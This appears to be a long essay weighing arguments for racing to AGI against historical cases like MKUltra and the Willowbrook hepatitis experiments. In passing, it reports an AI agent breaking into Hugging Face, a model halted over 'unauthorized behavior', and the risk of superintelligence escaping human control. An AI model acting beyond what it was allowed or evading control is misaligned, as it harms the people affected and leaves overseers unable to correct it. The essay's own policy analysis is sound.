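John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist for 26 years, had worked on brainwashing, the supposed power of Chinese and North Korean interrogators to remake a prisoner's mind. He told the senators that he and his colleagues became "pretty well convinced" that prisoners confessed because of the interrogators' technique, not a drug. The interrogators isolated a prisoner, put him under prolonged stress and kept questioning him. By the early 1960s Gittinger was satisfied that the exotic version of brainwashing did not exist. He complained that the film *The Manchurian Candidate* had set everyone back because it "made something impossible look plausible".

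His testimony removes one of the main reasons to believe the intent premise, but others remain, since LSD was a real drug that a hostile service could have put in someone's drink. Gittinger was also speaking for himself, years later, and his colleagues may not have shared his view at the time.

In the spring of 1963 a CIA inspector, John Vance, learned of the tests on unsuspecting people, and the resulting report stopped them. That December, though the fear of a rival had weakened, Helms, by then head of covert operations, argued for continuing them. He wrote that he shared the general distaste, but that the agency had to "keep current on enemy capabilities" and "maintain an offensive capability". The passage that the Church Committee quotes includes no evidence about what the enemy could do. Helms also turned down a proposal to stop the tests at home and continue them abroad, because earlier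 operations there had let too many foreigners learn of the CIA's role. Ten years earlier officials had at least pointed to particular reports, but now the possibility of a rival was reason enough, as one would expect of a rationalization.

Gottlieb may not have rated the results highly. The National Security Archive's *LSD, Assassination Plots, Domestic Spying Highlights of Sidney Gottlieb Depositions* (2025) covers his testimony to the Church Committee's staff, and one of its headings quotes the verdict that the LSD tests and operations were "probably not a high pay-off program". Another heading quotes a military proposal to use LSD "on a fairly large scale" in Vietnam, which goes well beyond protecting captured Americans.

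Nobody can test the premises more thoroughly than this, because in January 1973 Helms, then CIA director, told Gottlieb to destroy MKUltra's records, and Gottlieb's staff did so. Seven boxes survived because a budget office had sent them to a storage center in 1970 and filed them under its own name. A CIA employee answering Freedom of Information requests found them in 1977, but they hold mostly vouchers and approvals of funds. The Church Committee had already concluded that it could not reconstruct how the CIA used the drugs overseas. Whatever Helms's motive was, his order also destroyed any evidence that could have vindicated the program.

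The history also includes a counterexample to the no-agreement premise. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to give up its own. Three months later he extended the order to toxins. But a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order, and it went undetected in a little-used laboratory for five years.

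### The case for staying ahead of China

People now worry about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that a country which controls it while others don't would gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate the world completely), that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or will race.

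Powerful people hold this view or a similar one. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and called it "imperative" that America and its allies win. A congressional commission on China had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones.

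Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most careful version of this argument in 2024. He accepted that superintelligence could escape human control and saw this as a reason to move faster. He argued that a country with a large lead can "cash in" part of it, for instance by spending extra months on safety at the most dangerous moment, while a country that is only just ahead cannot. He also argued that a large lead would let a country negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

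This is a good argument, and it answers the simplest objection to racing, that speed and safety are opposites. Its premise about the stakes also has support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but calls the fear of permanent totalitarian rule through superintelligence reasonable. It adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, which weakens the premise without refuting it. Most people who would rather live under an elected government than under the Chinese Communist Party are not irrational to care which one reaches superintelligence first.

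Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also ask how Washington would reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack first. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a developer doing roughly what Aschenbrenner recommended, although the delay uses up the company's lead over other American firms as well as any lead over China.

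### Is China racing?

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) found that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence about investment and resources supports the claim that China is racing toward AGI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe the story, while others may be exaggerating it. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which gains from looser rules. That financial interest is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

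Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to conditions they would not expect in a real race. When they wrote, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many developers published their models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues made a similar point in October 2026, saying that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Their paper isn't independent confirmation, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of its three authors.

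Rendall and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, an NBC News report from October 2025 headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", and they say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a Chinese program could be hidden, as MKUltra was. The United States ran 149 MKUltra subprojects for over a decade, and the Church Committee found no evidence that anyone had told Congress about the drug tests. However, the CIA's fear of Soviet drugs shows how easy it is to assume the worst when evidence is missing. The premise about China's intent is unproven, and it is weaker than the confident language in Washington suggests.

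Intent can also change. If China's leaders hear every month that America is determined to dominate the world with AI, they may decide that they have to race, as the farmer's neighbor would. Acting on the argument can therefore make its first premise true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a potential self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Whether speed would decide the matter

Neither paper measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. That gap determines how long the United States could pause alone without losing its lead. If the gap is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind, his plan requires either that China slow down too or that Americans accept losing first place.

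A rival that is behind can catch up in several ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that each advance at the frontier costs more than the last, while copying stays cheaper. A competitor can distill a model, which means training its own system on the answers the leading model gives to ordinary customers. It can also steal the weights. On a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state spies, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

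These facts support the ability premise but weaken the effect premise. If China can steal or copy the best American model within months, it is a serious competitor, but faster American development would mostly give it a better model to steal. The argument from rivalry requires China to be close enough to win but not so close that it can copy whatever America builds. This is possible, but people who invoke the race rarely explain why they think it is the case.

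Supporters of racing reply that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might grow into an enormous one before anybody could copy the leader's work. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up gives this some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also be when people are most likely to lose control of their systems, in which case no country has the advantage. They are right about the danger, but they haven't shown that the advantage is out of reach, so a developer who is confident of keeping control can still accept the effect premise.

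The danger changes the stakes premise more than the effect premise. Rendall and colleagues list three ways for a race to end badly: the other side wins, the rivals go to war, or nobody controls the result. War might come because one country tries to stop the other from winning. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on data centers less likely but much worse if it happens. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Loss of control would hurt the winner as much as the loser. A fair comparison therefore weighs the harm of a Chinese victory against the added risk of war or loss of control from racing, rather than against a safe American victory.

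### Companies and countries

The race between AI companies is easy to confirm. Their own leaders and employees describe it, and outsiders can see the rival products coming out.

Evidence about the race with China does not carry over to the race between American companies. When Anthropic hurries because OpenAI is about to release a model, China may have nothing to do with it. To justify that hurry, an Anthropic employee would have to show that the world is worse off if OpenAI leads. Anthropic's founders believe something like this, and OpenAI's leaders presumably believe the reverse. If so, at least one group is mistaken, and both have a stake in the answer.

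The no-agreement premise is also much weaker between companies in the same country. The US government can bind any two American firms, and a law that slows every developer equally leaves their order roughly unchanged. If a company says it can't slow down because its American competitors won't, that is a strong reason to regulate all of them. Anthropic has publicly drawn this conclusion. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between countries, where nobody has the authority to make the rules.

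### A two-player example

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race between two countries as a game in which each side chooses to hold back or race. The numbers below are our side's payoffs, following one of their versions. The other side's payoffs mirror ours.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 1 |

If the other side holds back, racing gives us a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If it races, racing gives us 1 instead of 0. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say no one can risk slowing down.

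Verification alone doesn't help here. If perfect inspectors report that China has stopped, racing is safe for us and has a payoff of 4, so we race. An agreement also needs enforcement, meaning a penalty that changes the payoffs. Racing raises our payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other side does, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to be more than 1. A penalty of 4 works if inspectors catch more than one cheater in four.

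Suppose that a country racing alone runs a serious risk of an accident that hurts everybody, including itself. The value of racing alone then falls from 4 to 2, while the other values stay the same. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, though it still does better to race if its rival races. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

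Verification can supply trust. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is holding back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to us and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Inspectors don't have to catch every violation, and no penalties are needed, as long as each side can see that the other is more likely than not to be holding back.

The cut to 2 is larger than the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, level with mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does equally well if the other side holds back and better if it doesn't, so the slightest doubt about the other side makes racing the better choice. Their case for restraint becomes firm only when they also raise the payoff for mutual restraint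 from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation itself. On those numbers, holding back is better once *p* is above one third. They ask readers to trust the order of the payoffs more than the exact figures, and they leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is.

The two sides may also disagree about the payoff in the lower right-hand corner of the table, where both countries race. If a race between two reckless countries would probably end in human extinction, then racing together is worse than losing. If the payoff there is −1 instead of 1, we should hold back even when China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. Other people think losing is worse than racing together. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials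 might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. Much of the argument about racing depends on how people rank these two outcomes, which no inspection regime can settle.

Inspectors would have an advantage because training frontier models probably still takes very large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. That advantage may not last, because better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. Inspection could also reveal commercial or military secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. Inspectors would also have to be able to find what a government's own officials have missed, as happened with the 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

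Both sides also have reason to cooperate without a treaty, because neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing a method for keeping AI under control would similarly mean giving up some secrecy to reduce the risk of an accident that both sides fear.

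### The race as a reason for fewer rules

The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the race, and the president wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" OpenAI has argued that particular rules, including rules on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

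Even if all five premises hold, they support removing only those rules that slow American developers enough to change who wins. A four-week safety test can lose America first place only if China is within four weeks, or if the delays add up. If five successive models each had to wait four weeks before work on the next could begin, the total delay would be twenty weeks. A developer can calculate that delay and compare it with the lead. A copyright rule might raise a developer's expenses without delaying anything, so an objection to it on grounds of national security needs the same calculation.

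Some rules help a country win. Requiring developers to protect their model weights from foreign spies would slow them a little, but it would slow China a lot if China depends on copying. People who take the race seriously should want that rule most. Requiring companies to report break-ins by their own AI agents, as OpenAI reported the one at Hugging Face, would take little time and show the government which developers are close to a serious accident.

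Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if someone can stop when the test finds them. They call this ability to stop "capability restraint", a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A country that commits to never slowing down has given it up. They add that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A government that removes rules to win the race, while relying on developers' safety research to make winning safe, therefore weakens that research.

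The speeding driver's test also applies to governments. If Washington is really deregulating to stay ahead of China, it should be just as concerned about anything else that helps China catch up. Instead it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and it lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A defender could say that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, and that may be the real reason. But officials who risk strengthening a rival for the sake of trade, yet refuse to delay for a safety test because they fear the same rival, should explain to the public how they weighed the two risks.

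## The argument that it will happen anyway

People who say that something "will happen anyway" may mean that the harm would have reached the victims whatever anyone did, or that somebody else would have done the work. A burglar who takes the silver from a burning house makes the first claim if he says the fire would have melted it, and we can check this by asking how far the fire had spread. A burglar in a bad neighborhood makes the second claim if he says someone else would have broken in. We can check this by asking who else was on the street that night, but even if there were many other burglars, that may not excuse him.

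Doctors who defended harmful research mostly argued that the victims would have been harmed anyway, as the Nazi doctors did when they said that their prisoners were due to die. The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is rare in the history of medical research. It is much more common among people who work on weapons and on AI.

### The children at Willowbrook

Saul Krugman (1986) defended his hepatitis experiments at New York's Willowbrook State School thirty years after they began. In *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*, he described a school built for 3,000 children that held more than 4,000 by 1955 and later more than 6,000. At night the staff almost had to climb over beds to reach the children. Most of the children were not toilet trained, and hepatitis A, as the disease is now called, spreads through feces.

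Krugman's team surveyed the disease for a year and then proposed to deliberately infect a small number of newly admitted children. The bioethicist Carl Elliott wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2024 that about 48 children a year entered a separate research unit, most of them between three and ten years old. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics in pandemics, puts the total at more than 700, of whom almost 100 swallowed the virus.

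The theologian Paul Ramsey worked out the design from the published reports. His analysis is printed in *The Willowbrook Letters* with the letters to *The Lancet* from Goldby, Krugman and colleagues (1971). In one experiment the researchers injected children with gamma globulin, a blood product containing antibodies. They then fed some of the children virus from the feces of infected patients and kept the others as controls. They chose a dose that they expected to give jaundice to half the people who took it, and later doubled it. They hoped that a child exposed to the virus while the antibodies gave some protection would gain lasting immunity.

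In his 1971 letter, Krugman wrote that susceptible children caught hepatitis within 6 to 12 months of arriving. He said the disease was mild at their age and that the unit protected them from the dysentery, parasites and respiratory infections of the ordinary wards. Another doctor, Geoffrey Edsall, added that a known, timed and controlled infection was better for a patient than an untimed and uncontrolled one. The argument is reasonable if its premise is true, and parents who held chickenpox parties before there was a vaccine reasoned the same way.

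### Whether infection was inevitable

Krugman originally said it was inevitable that most of the new children would acquire the disease, according to History of Vaccines' *vaccine testing and vulnerable human subjects*. By 1971 Edsall put the figure at virtually 100 percent. Joel Howell and Rodney Hayward of the University of Michigan later used Krugman's published data to estimate that a child outside the study had a 30 to 53 percent chance of infection, Elliott reports. By that estimate, if a dose infected 100 children, 47 to 70 of them would otherwise have escaped infection.

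In his 1986 article, Krugman pointed out that blood tests in the 1970s had found signs of past hepatitis in more than 90 percent of the residents. Both figures could be right, because the tests pick up any past infection, and a child who had lived at Willowbrook for ten years would have had many chances to catch it. But if they are, the claim about the first 6 to 12 months is wrong. A child who would have caught hepatitis after five years might have gone home or received gamma globulin by then.

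Krugman's own trials confirmed that a large enough dose of gamma globulin protected children for seven or eight months. The British physician M. H. Pappworth cited the head of the state's mental hygiene department, who had said that a program of gamma globulin injections cut hepatitis at Willowbrook by more than 80 percent during most of the years of the experiments. Ramsey observed that Peace Corps workers regularly received the injections before going abroad, and thought the children deserved at least as much.

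Some of these children might not have been admitted to Willowbrook without the study. Pappworth, relying on Henry Beecher, wrote that Willowbrook told parents it was closing because of overcrowding, and a week or two later offered places in the hepatitis unit to families who agreed to the research. Krugman compared the research unit with the ordinary wards, but if this account is right, a child whose parents refused might have stayed at home, where he would probably not have caught hepatitis.

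### Who could have changed the conditions

Ramsey thought the institution could have cleared the infection. Its patients lived in 18 buildings spread over about 400 acres, so the state could have housed new arrivals elsewhere while it dealt with the disease one building at a time. Researchers could also have recruited from the staff, nearly 1,000 adults who worked around the same virus and could consent.

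Krugman answered that he was a consultant on infectious diseases and had no power over the crowding. "Society had created a problem, but it provided no solution," he wrote. The director had written to about 5,000 parents to ask whether they would discuss taking their children home. Twenty-four replied, and two children left.

That is a fair account of what one doctor could do, but it doesn't excuse the state. By Krugman's own list, the New York State Department of Mental Hygiene approved the first proposal in 1956, so the department responsible for the overcrowding approved experiments that were justified by it. The conditions weren't permanent, either. In 1972 the television reporter Geraldo Rivera broadcast film of naked children on filthy floors. Parents sued, and a 1975 decree required the state to create places for the residents in the community, according to Elliott.

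### Infecting a child and failing to protect one

Stephen Goldby, the doctor who began the exchange in *The Lancet*, would have objected even if Krugman had been right about the risk. He wrote that a pediatrician's duty at Willowbrook was to try to improve the situation, "not to turn it to his advantage for experimental purposes". He thought parental consent was irrelevant because the experiment could not benefit the child.

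Edsall would reply that the child ends up with the same infection either way, and with better care. But when a child catches hepatitis on the ward, the institution has failed to protect him, while a doctor who feeds him the virus has caused the illness and is responsible for any complication. In *Were Tuskegee & Willowbrook 'studies in nature'?*, the historian David Rothman (1982) asked what should count as a study in nature, meaning one that only observes what would have happened without the researcher. Willowbrook fits that definition poorly because the researchers supplied the virus.

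Krugman's team also didn't know exactly what it was supplying. It injected some children with what we now call hepatitis B, which spreads through blood and other body fluids and can cause cirrhosis and liver cancer. Elliott argues that Krugman could not say these children would have caught it anyway, because it was not endemic at Willowbrook, and he quotes Krugman's remark that the 1955 survey had found signs only of hepatitis A. Elliott seems to be mistaken, because Krugman reports in the same article that his team later tested stored blood and found that both kinds had been endemic since 1956.

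But until 1967, the Willowbrook researchers believed they were dealing with one disease. A doctor who doesn't know which virus he is giving can't know that the child would have caught it anyway. The problem went well beyond Willowbrook. In *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of Sydney Halpern's history of the American hepatitis experiments, Cohen (2023) explains that the researchers unknowingly infected people with a mixture of hepatitis A, B and C. Krugman called hepatitis B generally mild in the Willowbrook children, but Elliott cites government figures showing that about 30 percent of infected people under nineteen develop a chronic infection, compared with 2 to 6 percent of adults, and the damage can appear long after a study ends.

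In 1986 Krugman agreed that ends do not justify means, but said that this did not apply to Willowbrook, where all the children were constantly exposed to the virus. He was as convinced as ever that the studies were ethical. There is some reason to suspect that he was rationalizing. He had hoped that infection with one virus might protect children against the other, but he continued the studies after learning, by 1967, that many children had suffered two attacks. However, the new findings also suggested that newcomers would be exposed to both viruses, which supported his main premise, and a military advisory commission agreed in 1969 that he should continue.

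### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the claim that a replacement would do the work anyway its best-known form in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). His example is George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the laboratory will carry on without him, and if he refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples who will push the research harder. If George turns the job down, his family will suffer and the weapons will probably arrive sooner.

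A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm they lead to, has to say that George should take the job. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more preference to weigh, which he must drop whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would do more good overall. In Williams's view, each of us is more responsible for what we do ourselves than for what others do.

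Jonathan Glover had more sympathy with counting consequences. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he suspected that people who refuse to take part whatever the results may care more about their own innocence than about the people their refusal harms. But he also showed how the argument can mislead. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that an act whose effect is too small to notice can still be wrong, in proportion to its share of the total harm.

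### What the replacement argument needs

The argument fails if there is no replacement. An employer who can't hire George may have to pay more, wait longer or take someone less able, and whoever takes the post may leave another one empty. If few people in the world can do the work, a post may stay empty for a long time. Sometimes a whole profession stops doing a kind of work. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports no known study since Willowbrook's era that deliberately gave children a disease-causing infection. Recent studies with children have used only weakened vaccine strains.

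The replacement must also do the work about as soon and at least as harmfully. George's colleague says he knows the replacement would, and in a thought experiment we can believe him. In practice, the person who makes this prediction often wants to fill the job, so George would be wise to ask how his colleague knows about the zealous chemist.

The argument also requires that George's taking the job have no other bad effects. Anthropic hopes to pull other companies toward better safety practices by being at the front, but thezvi argues that its racing induces others to race too, so it can't assume that the race would have gone the same way without it. A resignation can also have side effects, if it warns people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

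The moral premise is that an act is permissible if it leaves the outcome unchanged. But if two assassins are each ready to shoot if the other misses, the victim will die whoever fires, and nobody would acquit the one who did. George's defenders can reply that, unlike the assassin, he might do some good inside the laboratory. That reply has some force, but George loses this excuse if he takes the job to keep a zealot out and then works as hard as the zealot would have.

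### The argument in AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and others later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk, who had also left, started xAI. The founders may have had good reasons, but each new company made it more likely that somebody else would build the technology. Google released its Bard chatbot only after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a sensation, so OpenAI probably made Google, which Altman had wanted to beat, move faster.

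In 2023 Altman told *The New York Times* that technology happens because it is possible, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The bomb is a bad example because it was possible in many countries with good physicists, but in 1945 only the United States had one, after spending about $2 billion. By November 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Altman's company wanted every frontier lab to share its promise to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control. That promise makes sense only if labs can choose not to build superintelligence.

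Some researchers who left AI companies describe the argument as a trap. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote that even if a lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up" (BGR, *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits*).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He posted that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, reproduces the post. In *The Indian Express*, the policy researchers Sharma and Monalisa conclude from his account that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. The bandits in the bean example are in the same position.

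Coxon resigned, the opposite of what George's colleague recommended. Anthropic can presumably hire someone else to do pretraining, so his absence alone may change little, but current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed some of his concerns. Two days after he resigned, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause. Siddiqui linked the new caution to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the security incidents, so we can't tell how much of that caution was due to Coxon.

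### Two essays about the future

Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for the idea of inevitability in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text's wording takes for granted and leaves out. He concludes that both men present advanced AI as the next stage of history, when it is the result of choices by particular companies and investors. Altman names the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then describes a "path to the Intelligence Age", as though the destination were already there, and he sums up decades of expensive and disputed research as "deep learning worked".

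Barkett's evidence about Amodei is weaker. The passage he relies on, about where humanity "was already headed", concerns democracy and the rule of law. Amodei argues that AI could get us there faster, and a person could believe that and still think AI is optional.

Barkett acknowledges that he read only two essays, has no evidence about whether readers believed them, and found no similar company to compare with the two he studied. He doesn't rule out that the rivals imitated each other or responded to the same market pressures. Another reader might also interpret the passages differently. Even if Altman and Amodei do write as if AI were inevitable, they could be right, and to judge that we have to estimate what would happen if a company stopped.

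### If one company withdraws

Suppose that three American companies, A, B and C, would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12, 14 and 16 months, and that a Chinese company, D, would reach it in 20. These gaps roughly match Amodei's estimate, quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose also, for now, that no company changes speed when a competitor leaves the race.

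| Who withdraws | Month of arrival | Delay | Who is first | Lead over the next company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | none | A | 2 months |
| C | 12 | none | A | 2 months |
| B | 12 | none | A | 4 months |
| A | 14 | 2 months | B | 2 months |
| A, B and C | 20 | 8 months | D | unknown |

If only C withdraws, nothing in the table changes. If only B withdraws, arrival is not delayed, and if only A withdraws, it is delayed by two months. But if all three withdraw, the delay is eight months, four times the total of their separate effects. Each company can therefore truthfully call its own effect small, even though the three together make a large difference.

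B's withdrawal is more useful than it looks because it doubles A's lead, and A could then spend up to four months on safety work without losing first place. Whether the world is better off with A or B in front is the same question about rivals discussed earlier.

If A closed, the others' speeds would probably change. A's engineers and chips would go elsewhere, and if they made B 10% faster, B would arrive after 14 ÷ 1.1 = 12.7 months, shrinking the delay to about three weeks. But B may owe some of its speed to copying A's methods and hurrying to match A's products. If B slowed by 20% without A, it would need 14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 months. C would then arrive first, after 16 months, a delay of four months. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose between these figures.

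The effect of a pause is easier to calculate than that of a withdrawal. If the others keep their speed, a pause by the leader delays arrival by the length of the pause or of its lead, whichever is shorter. With a two-month lead, A could pause for six weeks, delay arrival by six weeks and still be first. With a one-month lead, the same pause would delay arrival by only a month, and B would get there first. A six-week pause by B while A is in the lead would not delay arrival.

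So one company's restraint has little effect when it isn't leading, when its staff and chips move to a competitor, or when the next company is close behind. It has more effect when the leader is far ahead or the others follow it, and the most when several companies act together. Even an eight-month delay is shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help most. A delay that long would require China to slow down too, or Chinese developers to depend on American work more than this example assumes.

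### Companies that held back

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work for safety reasons. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company wrote in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on September 28 it halted the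 rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. During the delay, it plans to move well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company also postponed the general release of some new models. Amodei called these "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

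These cases disprove the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes it impossible for a developer to hold back. OpenAI paused in September without waiting for its rivals to agree or knowing whether they followed comparable standards. Both companies remained among the leading developers, and Anthropic later had a record stock market listing.

But the pauses were partial. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs, and Anthropic said its smaller-scale research would continue. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9. Delaying a training run doesn't necessarily delay capability, because researchers may use the interval to improve their methods and then train a better model.

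Outsiders also can't check the dates, as the newsletter's author complains, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan for November. He still believes the company moved something. Its filing for the stock market listing, dated October 26, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing is therefore better evidence than an essay, though it doesn't show how much the delay slowed Anthropic's progress.

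We know even less about how OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra affected the rest of the field. Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, which fits the argument that if one company holds back, another will take its place. But Anthropic might have released them on the same dates anyway, and they were not necessarily as risky as the model OpenAI shelved. Anthropic then announced a delay of its own, which is evidence against the argument if OpenAI's decision prompted it. It may not have, since Amodei explained the delay as holding his company to a higher standard.

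According to Amodei, Anthropic's delays have used up part of its lead. Neither company has described pausing long enough to give up first place, the case in which the argument about replacements would matter most.

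## The argument that experts should govern themselves

People who want a profession to govern itself usually claim both that only its members understand the work and that they will hold back when they should. Self-governance requires both claims to be true, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A working vaccine shows that its makers understood what they were doing. To learn whether they can restrain themselves, we have to look at what they did when restraint meant giving something up.

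Even when experts do know more than outsiders, that affects only what sort of person should check their work. Passengers can't land an airliner, but airlines still don't let pilots judge their own sobriety, and the technician who gives the breath test doesn't need to know how to fly. Crash investigators do need to understand aircraft, so governments hire engineers and pilots who don't work for the airline.

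### The rules doctors wrote

The American Medical Association approved a set of rules for experiments on people on December 11, 1946, two days after the Nuremberg doctors' trial opened. Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, traces them to a longer set by Andrew Ivy, a physician who testified for the prosecution. The judges later took most of the wording of the Nuremberg Code's main provisions from Ivy, so it would be unfair to dismiss the Code as the work of lawyers who didn't understand medicine.

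Most American doctors ignored the Code anyway, and Moreno gives four reasons. They thought the Nazis' conduct was too extreme to have any bearing on civilized researchers, and the camps too unlike normal places of research. They believed the Hippocratic tradition equipped the profession to police itself. They also thought the demand for the subject's own consent obviously couldn't apply to groups such as children, on whom doctors were already doing important research. This last reason contains a fair criticism, because the Code made no provision for people who can't consent, but it is also circular, since the question was whether doctors should be doing that research.

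Ivy may not have spoken for many of his colleagues. *Nuremburg and Research with Patients*, part of the 1995 report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes a doctor who had worked under him and thought the rules were largely Ivy's personal philosophy. In 1946 doctors didn't commonly ask patients for consent even to ordinary treatment. They thought what mattered was the patient's trust and the doctor's wish to do good. The association's judicial council didn't endorse informed consent as part of ordinary care until 1981.

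### Harvard and the Army's contracts

The Code had more support in the Pentagon than in the medical schools. In 1950 military and civilian officials discussed using "prisoner volunteers" to test how much radiation the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft could stand. Robert Stone, a physician advising them, said that only experiments on people could answer the question. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had sent Stone a letter requiring patients' written informed consent. Shields Warren, the head of the commission's biology and medicine division, objected that the country had only recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". Moreno reports that the Army opposed the prisoner experiments and the Navy favored them.

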